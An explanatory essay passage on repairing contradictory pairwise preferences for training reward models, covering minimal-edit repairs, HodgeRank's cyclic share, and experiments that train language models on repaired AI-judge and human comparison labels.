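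A unique best repair is much more common when every pair has a winner. There are 64 ways to choose the winners of the six pairs among four options. Of these, 24 are already consistent, 24 have the same shape as the gambles example and so have one best repair, and 16 contain a three-way cycle with three best repairs. The repair is therefore unique in 75% of cases, compared with 16.4% in the table. Real people don't pick winners at random, so 75% isn't an estimate for them either. But the difference suggests that much of the ambiguity comes from pairs people weren't asked to compare, so developers can reduce it by asking about those pairs.

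### When a repair overturns a consistent part

People often contradict themselves about some options but not others. Someone may rank fruit consistently and dairy products consistently, yet contradict herself when comparing fruit with dairy. A repair that changes the fewest comparisons sometimes changes even a ranking that was already consistent.

Suppose a labeller prefers answer P to Q, Q to R, and R to P. She also prefers Q to S and S to P, but can't compare R with S. Her preference for P over Q is part of both cycles, so reversing it removes both. The two rankings that change the fewest comparisons are Q-R-S-P and Q-S-R-P, which both put P last. Yet her preference for P over Q may be the one she is surest of, and the evidence against it is only indirect, from her comparisons of P and Q with R and S.

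*Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* also measured how often such losses occur for maximal consistent parts, which are sets of consistently ranked options that would become inconsistent if any other option were added. In the samples, an average part survived in 95% of the best repairs for six options and 93% for seven. These rates probably make the method look better than it is, because half the options in the random graphs have an arrow to themselves. Such options can't belong to any consistent part, so the parts are small and easy to preserve.

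A developer could require that every maximal consistent part appear in at least one of the proposed repairs. The essay proves that this can require a very long list of repairs. Suppose there are several three-way cycles, and every option in a higher cycle beats every option in the lower ones. A maximal consistent part then contains one arrow from each cycle. With ten cycles, or 30 options, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 such parts. A single ranking can keep at most two of the three arrows in each cycle, so it contains at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 of the parts. The list therefore needs at least 58 rankings. With 20 cycles it needs at least 3,326, and this lower bound grows exponentially with the number of cycles.

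Every minimal repair does keep one group of options above another if every option in the first beats every option in the second. Any ranking that put a member of the second group above a member of the first could be brought closer to the original answers by moving the whole first group back above the second. So if a labeller prefers each of three good answers to each of three bad ones, contradictions among the good answers can't cause a minimal repair to rank a bad answer above any of them.

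### Distance from a rational chooser

Economists use the same idea to measure how irrational someone is. Their data usually consist of menus and the option a person chose from each. In 1985, Houtman and Maks proposed finding the smallest set of choices to discard so that the rest fit a single ranking. The share discarded measures the inconsistency. Computing it is difficult in the same way as computing the repair. *Consistent Subsets* (2015) notes that Houtman and Maks's algorithm is impractical for larger datasets, and offers a fast approximate method for two-dimensional data and another that works in any number of dimensions.

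The measure counts every discarded choice equally, even though picking the worst of ten options is a bigger departure from a ranking than picking the second best. Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, therefore proposed the swaps index. For a given ranking, each choice costs as many swaps as there are options on the menu that rank above the chosen one. The index is the lowest average cost that any ranking can achieve:

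swaps index = minimum over rankings of Σ f(menu, choice) × (options on the menu ranked above the choice)

where f is the share of the data made up of that menu and choice. Suppose 99% of someone's choices fit a ranking of ten options, with ample evidence for every pair, and in the other 1% she chooses from the full menu. If she picks the second-best option there, the swaps index is 0.01, and if she picks the worst, it is 0.09. The Houtman-Maks measure is 0.01 in both cases. When every menu has only two options, a wrong choice always costs one swap, so both measures equal the share of comparisons that the nearest ranking overrules.

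Other economists measure inconsistency as an amount of money. Echenique, Lee and Shum, for instance, add up what a trader could extract from each of a consumer's cycles. Their index requires prices, which labellers' comparisons don't include.

Apesteguia and Ballester treat the ranking with the fewest swaps as the best guide to what is good for the person. They show it recovers her true preferences under a wide range of models where she makes random mistakes. Lu (2023) extended this result to shoppers' choices among bundles of goods, but the condition it needs fails for some models of how people err. The result also doesn't help against shared biases. If labellers usually choose the longer of two answers regardless of quality, the ranking with the fewest swaps will favour long answers.

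Apesteguia and Ballester also prove that almost every dataset has only one nearest ranking. This is consistent with the 9.9% in the table because their index uses the frequency of each choice, which can take any value between 0 and 1, so exact ties almost never happen. But a tiny difference in frequency can settle the ranking. In the earlier cycle of 70% majorities, with 90 comparisons of C and A and 100 of each other pair, A-B-C is the unique best repair because it overrules 123 labels, while the two next-best rankings each overrule 127. With 100 comparisons of every pair, all three would overrule 130. The ten missing comparisons put A first, as they did in the fitted rewards.

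### Arrows and the statements behind them

The main objection to minimal repair is that it counts comparisons without considering where they came from. One statement can produce many comparisons. For example, a user who says she prefers formal answers to casual ones has expressed a preference about every pair of answers that differ in tone.

*Eliminating Inconsistencies among CP-Theory Qualitative Preferences* (Rauer, Basu and colleagues, 2026) studies preferences given as statements of this kind. One of its examples has five statements about two unnamed properties. If we call the properties length and tone, there are four possible answers: short formal (SF), short casual (SC), long formal (LF) and long casual (LC).

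| Statement | Preferences it produces |
|---|---|
| 1. Formal over casual, whatever the lengths | SF over SC, SF over LC, LF over SC, LF over LC |
| 2. Among short answers, formal over casual | SF over SC |
| 3. Among casual answers, short over long | SC over LC |
| 4. Long over short, for the same tone | LF over SF, LC over SC |
| 5. Casual over formal, for the same length | SC over SF, LC over LF |

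Three pairs have arrows in both directions, so any repair must delete at least three of the nine arrows. One repair that deletes exactly three gives the ranking LF, SC, SF, LC. In this ranking, casual beats formal when both answers are short, but loses when both are long. Long beats short when both answers are formal, but loses when both are casual. No selection of the five statements produces this pattern. The ranking follows statements 1, 4 and 5 for some answers and breaks them for others.

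Rauer and colleagues instead remove whole statements. Dropping statements 3 and 5 leaves the ranking LF, SF, LC, SC. This also deletes three arrows, but every remaining arrow comes from a statement somebody made. Dropping 4 and 5 works too, but deletes four arrows. Counting deleted arrows alone doesn't distinguish the good three-arrow repair from the bad one.

Rauer and colleagues tested two versions of their method on artificial data, each time combining the statements of three simulated people who were individually consistent. One version removes the fewest statements, and the other removes the statements that delete the fewest arrows. In the simpler of two preference languages, removing the fewest statements deleted 1.06 times as many arrows as necessary, while deleting the fewest arrows removed 1.61 times as many statements as necessary. In the richer language, the figures were 1.3 and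 1.56. They conclude that removing the fewest statements is a good compromise, which seems right for this data.

Even a minimal repair can be large. In one of the biggest cases, the method discarded 158 of 468 statements and 1,870 of 4,024 arrows. The simulated people disagreed at random, so real groups with some common ground would probably lose less.

Developers can use this approach only if they know the statements. Most preference datasets record which answer won but not why. A labeller's ratings on separate criteria or her written comments might supply the reasons, but someone would first have to turn them into rules.

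### Weighting the comparisons

Another response to the objection is to weight each comparison by how much we trust it, and to minimize the total weight of the comparisons that the repair overrules. If the academic's three preferences have weights of 5, 3 and 1, the single best repair overrules the one with weight 1. Ailon and colleagues' approximation results also cover various weighted versions of the problem.

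Each comparison can be weighted by its reliability. Suppose there is a true ranking, and each comparison agrees with it with some probability p, independently of the others. If each comparison has the weight ln(p/(1 − p)), the ranking that makes the recorded answers most probable is the one that contradicts comparisons with the least total weight. A comparison that is right half the time has a weight of zero, and one that is right 90% of the time has a weight of about 2.2.

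The three-day retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* gives a rough estimate of p: about 0.71 for slight preferences and 0.85 for strong ones. The weights are then about 0.88 and 1.70. Suppose the woman in the four-gamble example strongly prefers D to A but has only slight preferences in the other pairs. Keeping D over A would mean overruling at least two slight preferences, such as A over B and A over C. Their total weight is about 1.77, just above 1.70, so the repair still overrules her one strong preference. However, only ten people took the retest, and a small change in either rate would reverse the result. The rates also measure how consistent people's preferences are, not whether they are correct.

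Weighting each comparison by its number of labels gives more influence to whichever pairs the developers happened to ask about most. Weighting by the percentage of labellers who chose the winner avoids this, but then a pair that one person judged can count as much as a pair that a thousand people judged. Labellers' ratings of their own confidence depend on how each person uses the scale.

Weights don't make the search easier, since the unweighted problem is the case in which all weights are equal. Shea-Blymyer and Young show in *Inspectable Incrementality in Minimum Feedback Arc Set Solving* that repeatedly deleting the lightest arrow that belongs to a circle can miss the best repair. In the example with answers P, Q, R and S, suppose P over Q has a weight of 3, R over P and S over P have a weight of 2 each, and the rest have a weight of 5. This method deletes the two arrows of weight 2,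 for a total of 4, although deleting only P over Q, with its weight of 3, would also break every circle.

Weighting also assumes that errors are independent. If a labeller misread the word "formal" once, every comparison based on that reading is wrong, and together they can outweigh several sound ones. The framework of Rauer and colleagues can handle part of this problem because it allows any penalty for discarding a set of statements. A developer could weight each statement once instead of every arrow it produces.

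Even a well-chosen repair discards the evidence that someone was torn between options. Fitting Bradley-Terry rewards to the original answers about the gambles gives A and B equal rewards, 1.1 higher than those of C and D. After the repair, every answer agrees with the ranking A, B, C, D. As with any unanimous labels, widening the gaps between rewards then always improves the fit, so there is no best set of rewards. Developers can avoid both problems by keeping the overruled comparison at a reduced weight, or by using a method such as Hodge decomposition, which fits scores to the answers and measures how much the answers depart from them.

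## Repair by fitting consistent scores

Hodge decomposition separates a flow into a part that runs downhill and a part that goes round in circles. *Statistical Ranking and Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) applied it to comparisons in a method known as HodgeRank.

HodgeRank uses the strength of each preference as well as its direction. If one person rates answer A 5 and answer B 3, the strength can be the difference, 2. If many people choose between A and B, it can be the share who chose A minus the share who chose B. It can also be the logarithm of the first share divided by the second, which is the reward gap in the Bradley-Terry formula.

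### The least-squares problem

Write Y_ij for the average strength with which people prefer option i to option j (negative if they prefer j), and w_ij for the number of times they compared the two. HodgeRank chooses the scores s that minimize

Σ w_ij (s_i − s_j − Y_ij)²

where the sum covers every pair that somebody compared. The minimum is zero only if the strengths add up, so that A beats C by as much as A beats B plus as much as B beats C.

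When every pair has the same number of comparisons, an option's score is the sum of its margins divided by the number of options. Suppose a labeller prefers A to B by 2, B to C by 2, and C to A by 1. A beats B by 2 and loses to C by 1, so its score is (2 − 1)/3, or 1/3. B scores 0 and C scores −1/3.

| Preference | Recorded strength | Score gap | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 2 | 1/3 | 5/3 |
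| B over C | 2 | 1/3 | 5/3 |
| C over A | 1 | −2/3 | 5/3 |

The leftover strength is 5/3 on every step round the circle. It gives each option one win and one equal loss, so it puts none of them ahead. The squares of the recorded strengths add up to 9, of which the score gaps contribute 0.67 and the leftovers 8.33. The two parts always add up to the total in this way. The scores therefore account for about 7% of the squared strength, and the other 93% is the cyclic share. HodgeRank still produces the ranking A, B, C, but that ranking reflects little of the data.

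If the labeller instead prefers A to C by 1, her preferences no longer form a circle, and the scores become 1, 0 and −1. But the scores leave a strength of 1 unexplained in each comparison, and these leftovers still form a circle. They make up 3 of the 9 units of squared strength, or a third. The strengths would add up only if she preferred A to C by 4. The cyclic share therefore also includes strengths that don't add up, even when the order is consistent. A rating scale that stops at 2 could cause this without her being confused.

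### Triangles and longer loops

Jiang and colleagues divide the leftover strength again, into a part that circulates in triangles and a part that circulates only in longer loops. Suppose labellers prefer answer A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A, and nobody compares A with C or B with D. No three answers have all been compared with one another, so the contradiction lies entirely in a longer loop. If the developers then ask them to compare A and C, the loop splits into two triangles, and at least one of them must contain strengths that don't add up, whatever the labellers say. When people have compared every pair, the longer-loop part is always zero.

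Jiang and colleagues suggest that if most of the leftover strength is in triangles, the ranking is reliable for options far apart in it but not for close neighbours. They imagine gourmets who can't agree on an order for hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, or for caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all prefer the second group to the first. This doesn't always hold. In the earlier example with four of Tversky's gambles, the person compared every pair, so all of the contradiction is in triangles, yet it comes from her choice between A and D, the two gambles that differ most.

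Separating the triangles from the longer loops also takes far more computation than finding the scores. For n options, finding the scores takes about n³ steps, while the separation can take about n⁹. With 100 options, that is a million steps compared with a billion billion.

For much chatbot data, neither figure matters, because each prompt has only two answers and one comparison between them. Such data contains no loops, so the cyclic share is zero however confused the labellers were. HodgeRank is more useful when the same options come up repeatedly, as on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between answers from two language models. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, found a cyclic part in these votes that was larger than sampling noise could explain, so no single score per model can reproduce them.

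### How to read the cyclic share

A cyclic share of zero is an unrealistic target. Suppose a labeller ranks nine answers without contradicting herself, and the developers record each win as a strength of 1. The first answer beats the second by 1 and the second beats the third by 1, so the first should beat the third by 2, but the developers recorded 1. Such mismatches produce a cyclic share of 26%. If she tossed a coin for every pair instead, the share would average 78%. In general, the share for n options is (n − 2)/(3n) for a perfect ranking and averages (n − 2)/n for coin tosses, so a share of 30% is good for nine answers but poor for three.

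*Friend-Based Ranking in Practice* (Bloch and Olckers, 2021) shows that, with three options, a perfect ranking has a cyclic share of 1/9. It also applies HodgeRank to 423 Indonesian hamlets, in each of which nine households ranked one another by wealth. Most hamlets had a cyclic share of around 0.15, and Bloch and Olckers suspect that some of this came from how they measured strength. That seems likely, because nine households in complete agreement about every pair would have produced 0.26. Disagreement about households of similar wealth brings the average margins between them closer to zero, which can make the strengths add up better.

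The choice of strength can change the result a great deal. Jiang and colleagues ranked six films from Netflix customers' star ratings, using only pairs that the same customer had rated in the same month. The cyclic share was 30% when they used the share of customers preferring each film, but 77% when they used the average difference in stars. (For a third measure, based on ratios of stars, the paper prints 115%, which is impossible for a share of a total.)

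The cyclic share also depends on how often people compared each pair. In the earlier cycle, 70% of labellers prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C and 70% prefer C to A. With 100 comparisons of each pair and strengths measured in log odds, the cyclic share is 100%. With only 10 comparisons of C and A, the share drops to 36%, although the labellers' preferences are the same. Weighting all pairs equally brings it back to 100%, but gives rarely compared pairs as much influence as the rest.

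### HodgeRank and minimal editing compared

*Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* compares HodgeRank with the repair that changes the fewest comparisons. The paper gives every preference a strength of 1 so both methods start from the same information.

| Criterion | Fewest changes | HodgeRank |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | No known fast method for all large cases | About n³ steps |
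| Results | Often several rankings | One set of scores |
| Ties | Never | Possible |
| Consistent parts preserved, 6 options | 95% | 88% |
| Consistent parts preserved, 7 options | 93% | 83% |
| A group that beats all other options stays above them | Proved | Conjectured |

HodgeRank gives a single result partly because it allows ties. For the academic with three contracts, minimal editing gives three rankings, while HodgeRank gives all three contracts a score of zero. If her software agent needs a strict ranking, someone still has to break the tie, and with n tied options there are n! ways to do so. But the tied scores at least don't imply a favourite that she doesn't have. The cyclic share also distinguishes her from someone who is indifferent, because hers is 100%, while an indifferent person has no preference strengths to explain.

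HodgeRank is worse at preserving the parts of a person's preferences that were already consistent. With ten options, it preserved them 70% of the time on average, even though the test counted a tie as preserving an order. In the earlier example, a labeller prefers P to Q, Q to both R and S, and both R and S to P. HodgeRank puts Q first and P last, so it reverses her preference for P over Q, as minimal editing does, but it leaves R and S tied instead of putting one ahead.

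The conjecture in the last row of the table held for every graph on up to five options and for random graphs on up to 13. It fails when preferences can differ in strength. Suppose labellers prefer A to B by 1, A to C by 1, and B to C by 5. A is preferred to both other options, but the scores are 2/3 for A, 4/3 for B and −2 for C, so B comes first. Minimal editing would keep the ranking A, B, C because these preferences contain no contradiction.

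Xing constructs a similar case and attributes it to uneven attention. Labellers see some differences easily and overlook others, so a margin reflects how visible a difference is as well as how much it matters. A flaw in C that stands out next to B but is hard to spot next to A could produce the margins above. Every majority would be right, but the scores would still be in the wrong order. More labels would not help, because the margins would stay the same.

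When developers have only a handful of options and know only which one won each comparison, minimal editing seems the better way to preserve what people said. HodgeRank is more practical for large sets of options, and its main advantage is that it measures the contradictions in people's preferences that its scores cannot capture.

### Finding answers to ask about again

Developers can use the leftovers for individual pairs to decide which choices to ask about again. In the gambles example, HodgeRank gives A and B a score of 0.25 each, and C and D a score of −0.25 each. The scores put A ahead of D by 0.5, but the person preferred D by 1, so the leftover for that pair is 1.5. No other pair has a leftover above 1, so the choice between A and D is the obvious one to ask her about again. This doesn't work for a single triangle whose pairs have equal weight, because all three leftovers are the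 same size.

A large mistake can distort the fitted scores, because least squares gives big errors a lot of influence. Suppose someone's true scores for four answers are 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. She reports every margin correctly except the one between the first and last answers, which she mixes up, reporting a margin of 3 in the wrong direction. The fitted scores become 0, 0.5, −0.5 and 0, so her favourite answer drops from first place to a tie for second.

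*Robust Statistical Ranking* (Xu, Xiong and colleagues, 2014) presents a method for handling careless answers from online workers. The method can correct any comparison, but it penalizes each correction in proportion to its size. With a penalty rate of λ, it corrects only comparisons that would otherwise miss the score gap by more than λ. These corrections also identify suspect answers. With λ = 0.5, the method corrects the mistaken answer by 5 points and leaves the other five comparisons unchanged. The scores become 1.25, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.25, which is the right order.

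Developers can correct for position bias before looking for suspect data. This bias is a labeller's tendency to favour whichever answer comes first, and developers can estimate it by showing each pair in both orders. Suppose a labeller prefers A by 3 when A comes first, and B by 1 when B comes first. Half the sum of these margins, 2, is the position bias, and half their difference, 1, is her preference for A. *HodgeRank with Information Maximization for Crowdsourced Pairwise Ranking Aggregation* (2017) includes position bias as a separate part of the decomposition.

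A suspect answer may still be sincere. *HodgeRank with Information Maximization for Crowdsourced Pairwise Ranking Aggregation* treats the cyclic part as mostly noise and outliers, but Jiang and colleagues had already warned that a large cyclic part may be a real feature of people's preferences. The gambles support their caution. The comparison that stands out is D over A, the pair in which the difference in the chances of winning was easiest to see. Developers who corrected it automatically might overrule the person's most careful judgement. It is safer to use the leftovers to decide which questions to repeat. Another option is to keep the cyclic part, as *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) does with a preference model that adds a circular component to the usual reward.

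Developers also need to check whether a flagged pair is worth following up. In the film example, Jiang and colleagues flagged a pair when the circular strength in one of its triangles, spread evenly over the three sides, exceeded the pair's score gap. Only *Witness* and *October Sky* qualified, with ratios of 3.6 and 4.1. But their scores, 0.107 and 0.111, differed by only 0.004, so a circular strength of about 0.015, or 1.5 percentage points of customers, was enough to flag them. Another round of questions might well leave the two films nearly tied.

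### Preferences over gambles

HodgeRank can't repair every contradiction about gambles, because some can't be recorded with one number per pair of prizes. Let a be the strength of someone's preference for $1 million over nothing, and b the strength of her preference for $5 million over nothing. In the Allais choices, she prefers P to Q, which requires 0.11a to be greater than 0.10b, and S to R, which requires 0.11a to be less than 0.10b. *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* considers recording such a reversal with two arrows in opposite directions, but these would show only that the preference reverses, not which mixtures of prizes reverse it.

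Treating the four gambles as four separate options works no better. The graph then has one arrow from P to Q and another from S to R, which form no loop, so the cyclic share is zero. The contradiction disappears because the graph doesn't record that the two pairs of gambles differ in the same way.

A complete record of someone's preferences would include a preference for every pair of gambles. Even two prizes allow infinitely many gambles, and some patterns of preference among them have no finite description. *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* found no method for repairing arbitrary preferences of this kind and left the problem open. One of its readers suggested starting with preferences that break the axioms but are otherwise well behaved.

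A short list of recorded choices is easier to handle. Developers can require each gamble's score to be the probability-weighted average utility of its prizes, as in the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, and then fit the utilities by least squares. If each Allais choice has a strength of 1, matching both would require 0.11a − 0.10b to equal 1 for the choice between P and Q and −1 for the choice between R and S, where a and b are the utilities of $1 million and $5 million and $0 has a utility of zero. The least-squares compromise is zero, which implies indifference in both cases and makes $5 million worth only 1.1 times as much as $1 million. These utilities are coherent, but someone who chose P because she wanted a certain million would hardly recognize them as hers.

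## Training on repaired data: the experiments

A repair can make comparisons perfectly consistent without improving the trained model. Researchers have tested such repairs mostly on AI feedback, because a language model can cheaply compare every pair in a set of answers. The contradictions in these experiments therefore come from AI judges. In the one study that repaired human labels, they came mainly from errors the researchers had added.

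### How often AI judges contradict themselves

In *Taming the Judge* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), several language models judged sets of four answers, one that people had preferred and three that they had rejected. A judge's verdicts contained a cycle in 4.9% of the sets on average, and in 6.7% for the worst judge, Qwen3-32B. Cycles were far more common in *Language Model Preference Evaluation with Multiple Weak Evaluators* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), where GPT-4o compared ten answers to each problem. Its verdicts contained a cycle for 64% of programming problems and 38% of mathematics problems.

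Much of the difference probably comes from the size of the sets. A set of four answers contains 4 groups of three, while a set of ten contains 120. If each group independently had a 1 in 80 chance of being circular, about 5% of sets of four and 78% of sets of ten would contain a cycle. The ten answers also came from a single model, so many of them may have been about equally good, and a cycle among ten programs that all work does little harm.

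Cycles are only one kind of contradiction. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning with Logic*, use three tests:

- Transitivity is the share of random groups of five answers in which the verdicts contain no cycle.
- Commutativity is how often a judge sticks with the same answer when the two answers swap places.
- Negation invariance is how often a judge gives opposite replies to "which is better?" and "which is worse?"

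They tested models from 2023 and 2024. The table shows some of their results for judging how coherent a summary is, with two imaginary judges added for comparison:

| Judge | Agreement with people | Transitivity | Commutativity | Negation invariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63.6% | 95.1% | 59.9% | 51.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 66.3% | 82.5% | 67.5% | 65.8% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 72.7% | 93.1% | 72.8% | 84.9% |
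| Gemma-2-9B | 73.8% | 94.8% | 78.1% | 78.2% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 12% | 50% | 50% |
| Always picks the first answer | About 50% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The last row shows why transitivity alone is a poor test. To look for cycles, the researchers enter each pair once, in a fixed order. A judge that always picks the first answer therefore produces a perfectly transitive ranking that just repeats the order of the list. Mistral-7B has the highest transitivity of the four real judges, yet it changes its choice 40% of the time when the answers swap places.

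Asking the judges to reason before giving a verdict usually made their verdicts less transitive. DeepSeek-V2's transitivity fell from 93.1% to 79.4%, although its agreement with people rose slightly, to 74.9%. Liu, Guo and colleagues suspect that a judge reasoning about each pair separately may apply a different standard each time.

### Training a model on its own verdicts

*ContraSolver* (Zhang, Yin and Wan, 2024) was an early attempt to train on repaired preferences without an outside judge. A language model writes several answers to a prompt and then compares them itself, giving a probability for each preference. Suppose it prefers A to B with 90% confidence, B to C with 80%, and C to A with 60%. The method keeps the two more confident preferences and treats the third as the mistake. It then uses DPO to train the model to prefer A to B and B to C, in the hope that the model will also come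 to prefer A to C.

The researchers compared this with training on the same number of pairs chosen at random, and with a simple filter that kept the model's most confident verdicts. They tested two small models on harmful requests from a set called AdvBench, and on continuing film reviews in a positive tone:

| Training pairs | Llama-2-7B, harmless | Llama-2-7B, positive | Vicuna-7B, harmless | Vicuna-7B, positive |
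|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8% | 52.7% | 7.9% | 60.2% |
| Random | 71.9% | 79.5% | 21.2% | 65.1% |
| Most confident | 86.0% | 80.3% | 21.4% | 66.5% |
| ContraSolver | 90.0% | 87.2% | 21.7% | 72.1% |

Even random pairs raised Llama-2's score on film reviews by 27 points, so most of its improvement came simply from training on its own verdicts. Vicuna did about equally well on harmful requests whichever pairs it trained on. The researchers measured harmlessness crudely, by searching the answers for certain strings of text, but human raters who checked 100 of Llama-2's answers gave similar results.

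After training with ContraSolver, the share of prompts with contradictory verdicts fell by 2 to 3 percentage points for Llama-2 and by 6 to 12 points for Vicuna. But Zhang, Yin and Wan counted contradictions only before and after this training, and on the same prompts and answers it used. Training on random pairs might also have reduced contradictions, so the experiment doesn't show that the models improved because they became more consistent. The method also assumes that confident verdicts are more reliable, which the researchers acknowledge is unproven.

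### Deleting cycles at every training step

Deconflicted Graph Rewards (DGR), the method in *Taming the Judge*, repairs an AI judge's verdicts during training. The model writes several answers to a prompt, and the judge compares every pair. DGR deletes a minimum feedback arc set, the smallest set of verdicts whose removal breaks every cycle. Each answer's score is its remaining wins minus its remaining losses, and training makes answers that score above the average for their prompt more likely.

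Suppose a judge's verdicts on four answers follow the same pattern as the choices among four of Tversky's gambles, where D over A is the only preference in every cycle. Before the repair, A and B each have a score (wins minus losses) of 1, and C and D each have a score of −1. After DGR deletes the preference for D over A, the scores of A, B, C and D are 2, 1, −1 and −2, so training favours A over B.

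Liu, Zhang and colleagues used Qwen3-32B as the judge and trained two smaller Qwen3 models on 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. GPT-4.1 judged the trained models on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult requests, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged them on WritingBench. The main baseline scored each answer by its win rate without removing the preference cycles. Another used Elo ratings, as in chess, which update after each comparison.

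| Reward | Arena-Hard, 14B model | WritingBench, 14B model | Arena-Hard, 8B model | WritingBench, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 49.0 | 7.95 | 49.0 | 7.66 |
| Score from 1 to 10 for each answer | 48.5 | 8.18 | 50.0 | 7.89 |
| Win rate | 51.4 | 8.40 | 51.8 | 8.37 |
| Elo | 51.8 | 8.39 | 51.1 | 8.20 |
| DGR | 52.7 | 8.42 | 52.3 | 8.32 |

Compared with using win rates, removing cycles added 1.3 points on Arena-Hard for the larger model and 0.5 for the smaller one. It made almost no difference on WritingBench. These comparisons use the highest score each method reached at any point in two training runs, so the scores partly reflect luck, and noisier methods benefit more. The researchers report no margin of error for the differences.

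Another reason for caution is that DGR and the win-rate method give the model exactly the same training signal when a judge's verdicts contain no cycles or ties, because training rescales the scores within each set. If cycles were as rare in training as in the benchmark, the methods would differ on only about one in 15 sets of four answers. Cycles may well have been more common in training, where all the answers came from one model, but the effect still had to come from the sets that contained them.

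The researchers also compared several ways of breaking cycles with the 14B model. It scored 51.2 on Arena-Hard using win rates, 51.6 breaking cycles at random, 51.0 reversing verdicts and 52.7 using the full method, DGR. They conclude that finding the smallest repair is essential. But in the four-answer example, reversing D over A instead of deleting it gives scores of 3, 1, −1 and −3, which put the answers in the same order with slightly different gaps. If the reversing version changed the same verdicts as DGR, the 1.7-point difference between them looks more like variation between training runs than an effect of the repair. DGR's scores in this test also match those in the main experiment in every category, although the researchers say they gave the judge different instructions.

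In other tests, DGR beat the win-rate method with each of three judges, by an average of 1.3 points, and with each of four other sets of instructions. These results make it less likely that the advantage is pure chance. Still, the evidence supports only a small benefit on one benchmark, as measured by another AI judge.

Some of DGR's choices are arbitrary too. When three answers form a simple cycle, the win-rate method scores them equally. DGR instead deletes one of the three verdicts, which gives the answers scores of 1, 0 and −1. Which answer the model learns to prefer therefore depends on how the search breaks ties.

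### Selecting answers with several weak judges

PGED, the method of Hu and colleagues, adds up the verdicts of several judges before removing cycles. In their main test, Qwen2-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model, wrote ten answers to each question. Three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters compared the answers, and PGED picked a winner. The test is useful because four of the five question sets have definite answers to check against: programming problems with tests, two sets of mathematics problems, and GAIA, whose questions call for tools such as web search.

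| Judge | Average score, cycles kept | Average score, cycles removed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 52.0% | 53.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 52.7% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2-7B | 52.3% | 53.5% |
| Qwen2-72B | 53.1% | 55.0% |
| The three small judges together | 54.9% | 57.0% |

With the three small judges, removing cycles raised the score on programming problems from 69.3% to 71.9% and on the harder mathematics set from 74.3% to 76.6%. These results are the best evidence in this group of studies that repairing contradictions can help find correct answers, but the gains are small. There were only 164 programming problems, so 2.6 points is about four more solved. In further experiments, the same three judges averaged 56.1%, compared with 54.9% with cycles kept. That gain of 1.2 points is about half as large.

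PGED's ranking rule may exaggerate the benefit of removing cycles. It ranks each answer by how many others can be reached from it by following arrows from winner to loser. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats A, and all three beat D. A, B and C can each reach the other two and D, so they tie, and the rule breaks ties by the order of the answers' labels. If the version that keeps cycles uses the same rule, it chooses arbitrarily whenever the best answers form a cycle. Counting wins would be a fairer baseline. With Qwen2-72B as the judge, a Bradley-Terry fit averaged 53.9% and Elo 53.6%, compared with 55.0% for removing cycles, so the advantage was closer to one point than two.

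Hu and colleagues also prove that PGED recovers the true preferences if there are enough judges who make independent errors and are right more than half the time. Their proof gives a lower bound on the probability of success, but for three judges this bound is negative, so it guarantees nothing. If judges are right 70% of the time and rank ten answers, it takes about 375 judges to guarantee a 95% chance of success. The bound is for the worst case, so fewer judges may be enough in practice. But language models trained on similar text probably share many errors, which adding more judges doesn't remove.

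The researchers had another model write eight answers to each of 5,000 prompts and used PGED to pick one answer per prompt. They fine-tuned two small models on the chosen answers and scored the results with a reward model. Llama-2-7B scored 68.7 after training on PGED's choices and 66.6 after training on random ones. It scored 66.4, no better than with random selection, after training on the choices of ContraSolver, which the researchers used here only to choose answers. They didn't train a model on choices made by the same three judges with the cycles left in, so PGED's advantage could come from combining judges rather than from removing cycles.

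### Repairing damaged human labels

REPAIR, the method in *Aligning with Logic*, is the only one of these repairs tested on human comparisons. The paper used about 14,800 judgements of which of two summaries was better. These labels were already 98.4% transitive in groups of five, so the researchers reversed 10% of them at random, which lowered transitivity to 87.6%.

REPAIR then gives each summary a score equal to its wins minus its losses, divided by its number of comparisons. It ranks the summaries by score and replaces the original labels with every comparison the ranking implies, which roughly doubles the data. It can double the data again by adding a "which is worse?" version of each question.

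The researchers trained Llama-3-8B on the damaged labels or the repaired ones and tested it as a judge of new summaries. In a second experiment, they used only as many repaired comparisons as there were damaged ones. These figures come from the version submitted to ICML, a machine-learning conference that published the paper in 2025:

| Training data | Agreement with people | Transitivity | Commutativity |
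|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: none | 64.3% | 81.1% | 70.2% |
| First experiment: damaged labels | 70.3% | 91.9% | 88.4% |
| First experiment: repaired labels, twice as many | 70.1% | 95.4% | 91.2% |
| Second experiment: damaged labels | 71.3% | 92.4% | 79.6% |
| Second experiment: repaired labels, same number | 69.1% | 96.3% | 88.9% |

The repair made the model's verdicts about 4 points more transitive in both experiments. It didn't make the model agree with people more often, and with equal amounts of data, agreement fell by 2.2 points. Liu, Guo and colleagues attribute this fall to information lost when they sampled the repaired data, but they tested on only 200 sets of summaries, so chance could also explain it. The effect on commutativity is harder to judge because the two models trained on damaged labels, which should be nearly identical, differ by almost 9 points on this measure.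 That is about as much as the larger of the two gains from repair.

Training on repaired comparisons didn't teach the model to answer "which is worse?" questions correctly. Negation invariance stayed at about 61% until the researchers added such questions to the training data, then rose to 88%. The model became consistent in the ways its training examples demonstrated.

REPAIR's scoring rule can also discard preferences that no other preference contradicts. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to D, and nobody compared the other pairs, then B and C each have one win and one loss, so the rule ranks them equally and discards the preference for B over C. A Bradley-Terry fit keeps the whole order. A model trained on the ranking from such a fit agreed with people 71.2% of the time, about the same as with damaged labels, and its transitivity reached 98.6%.

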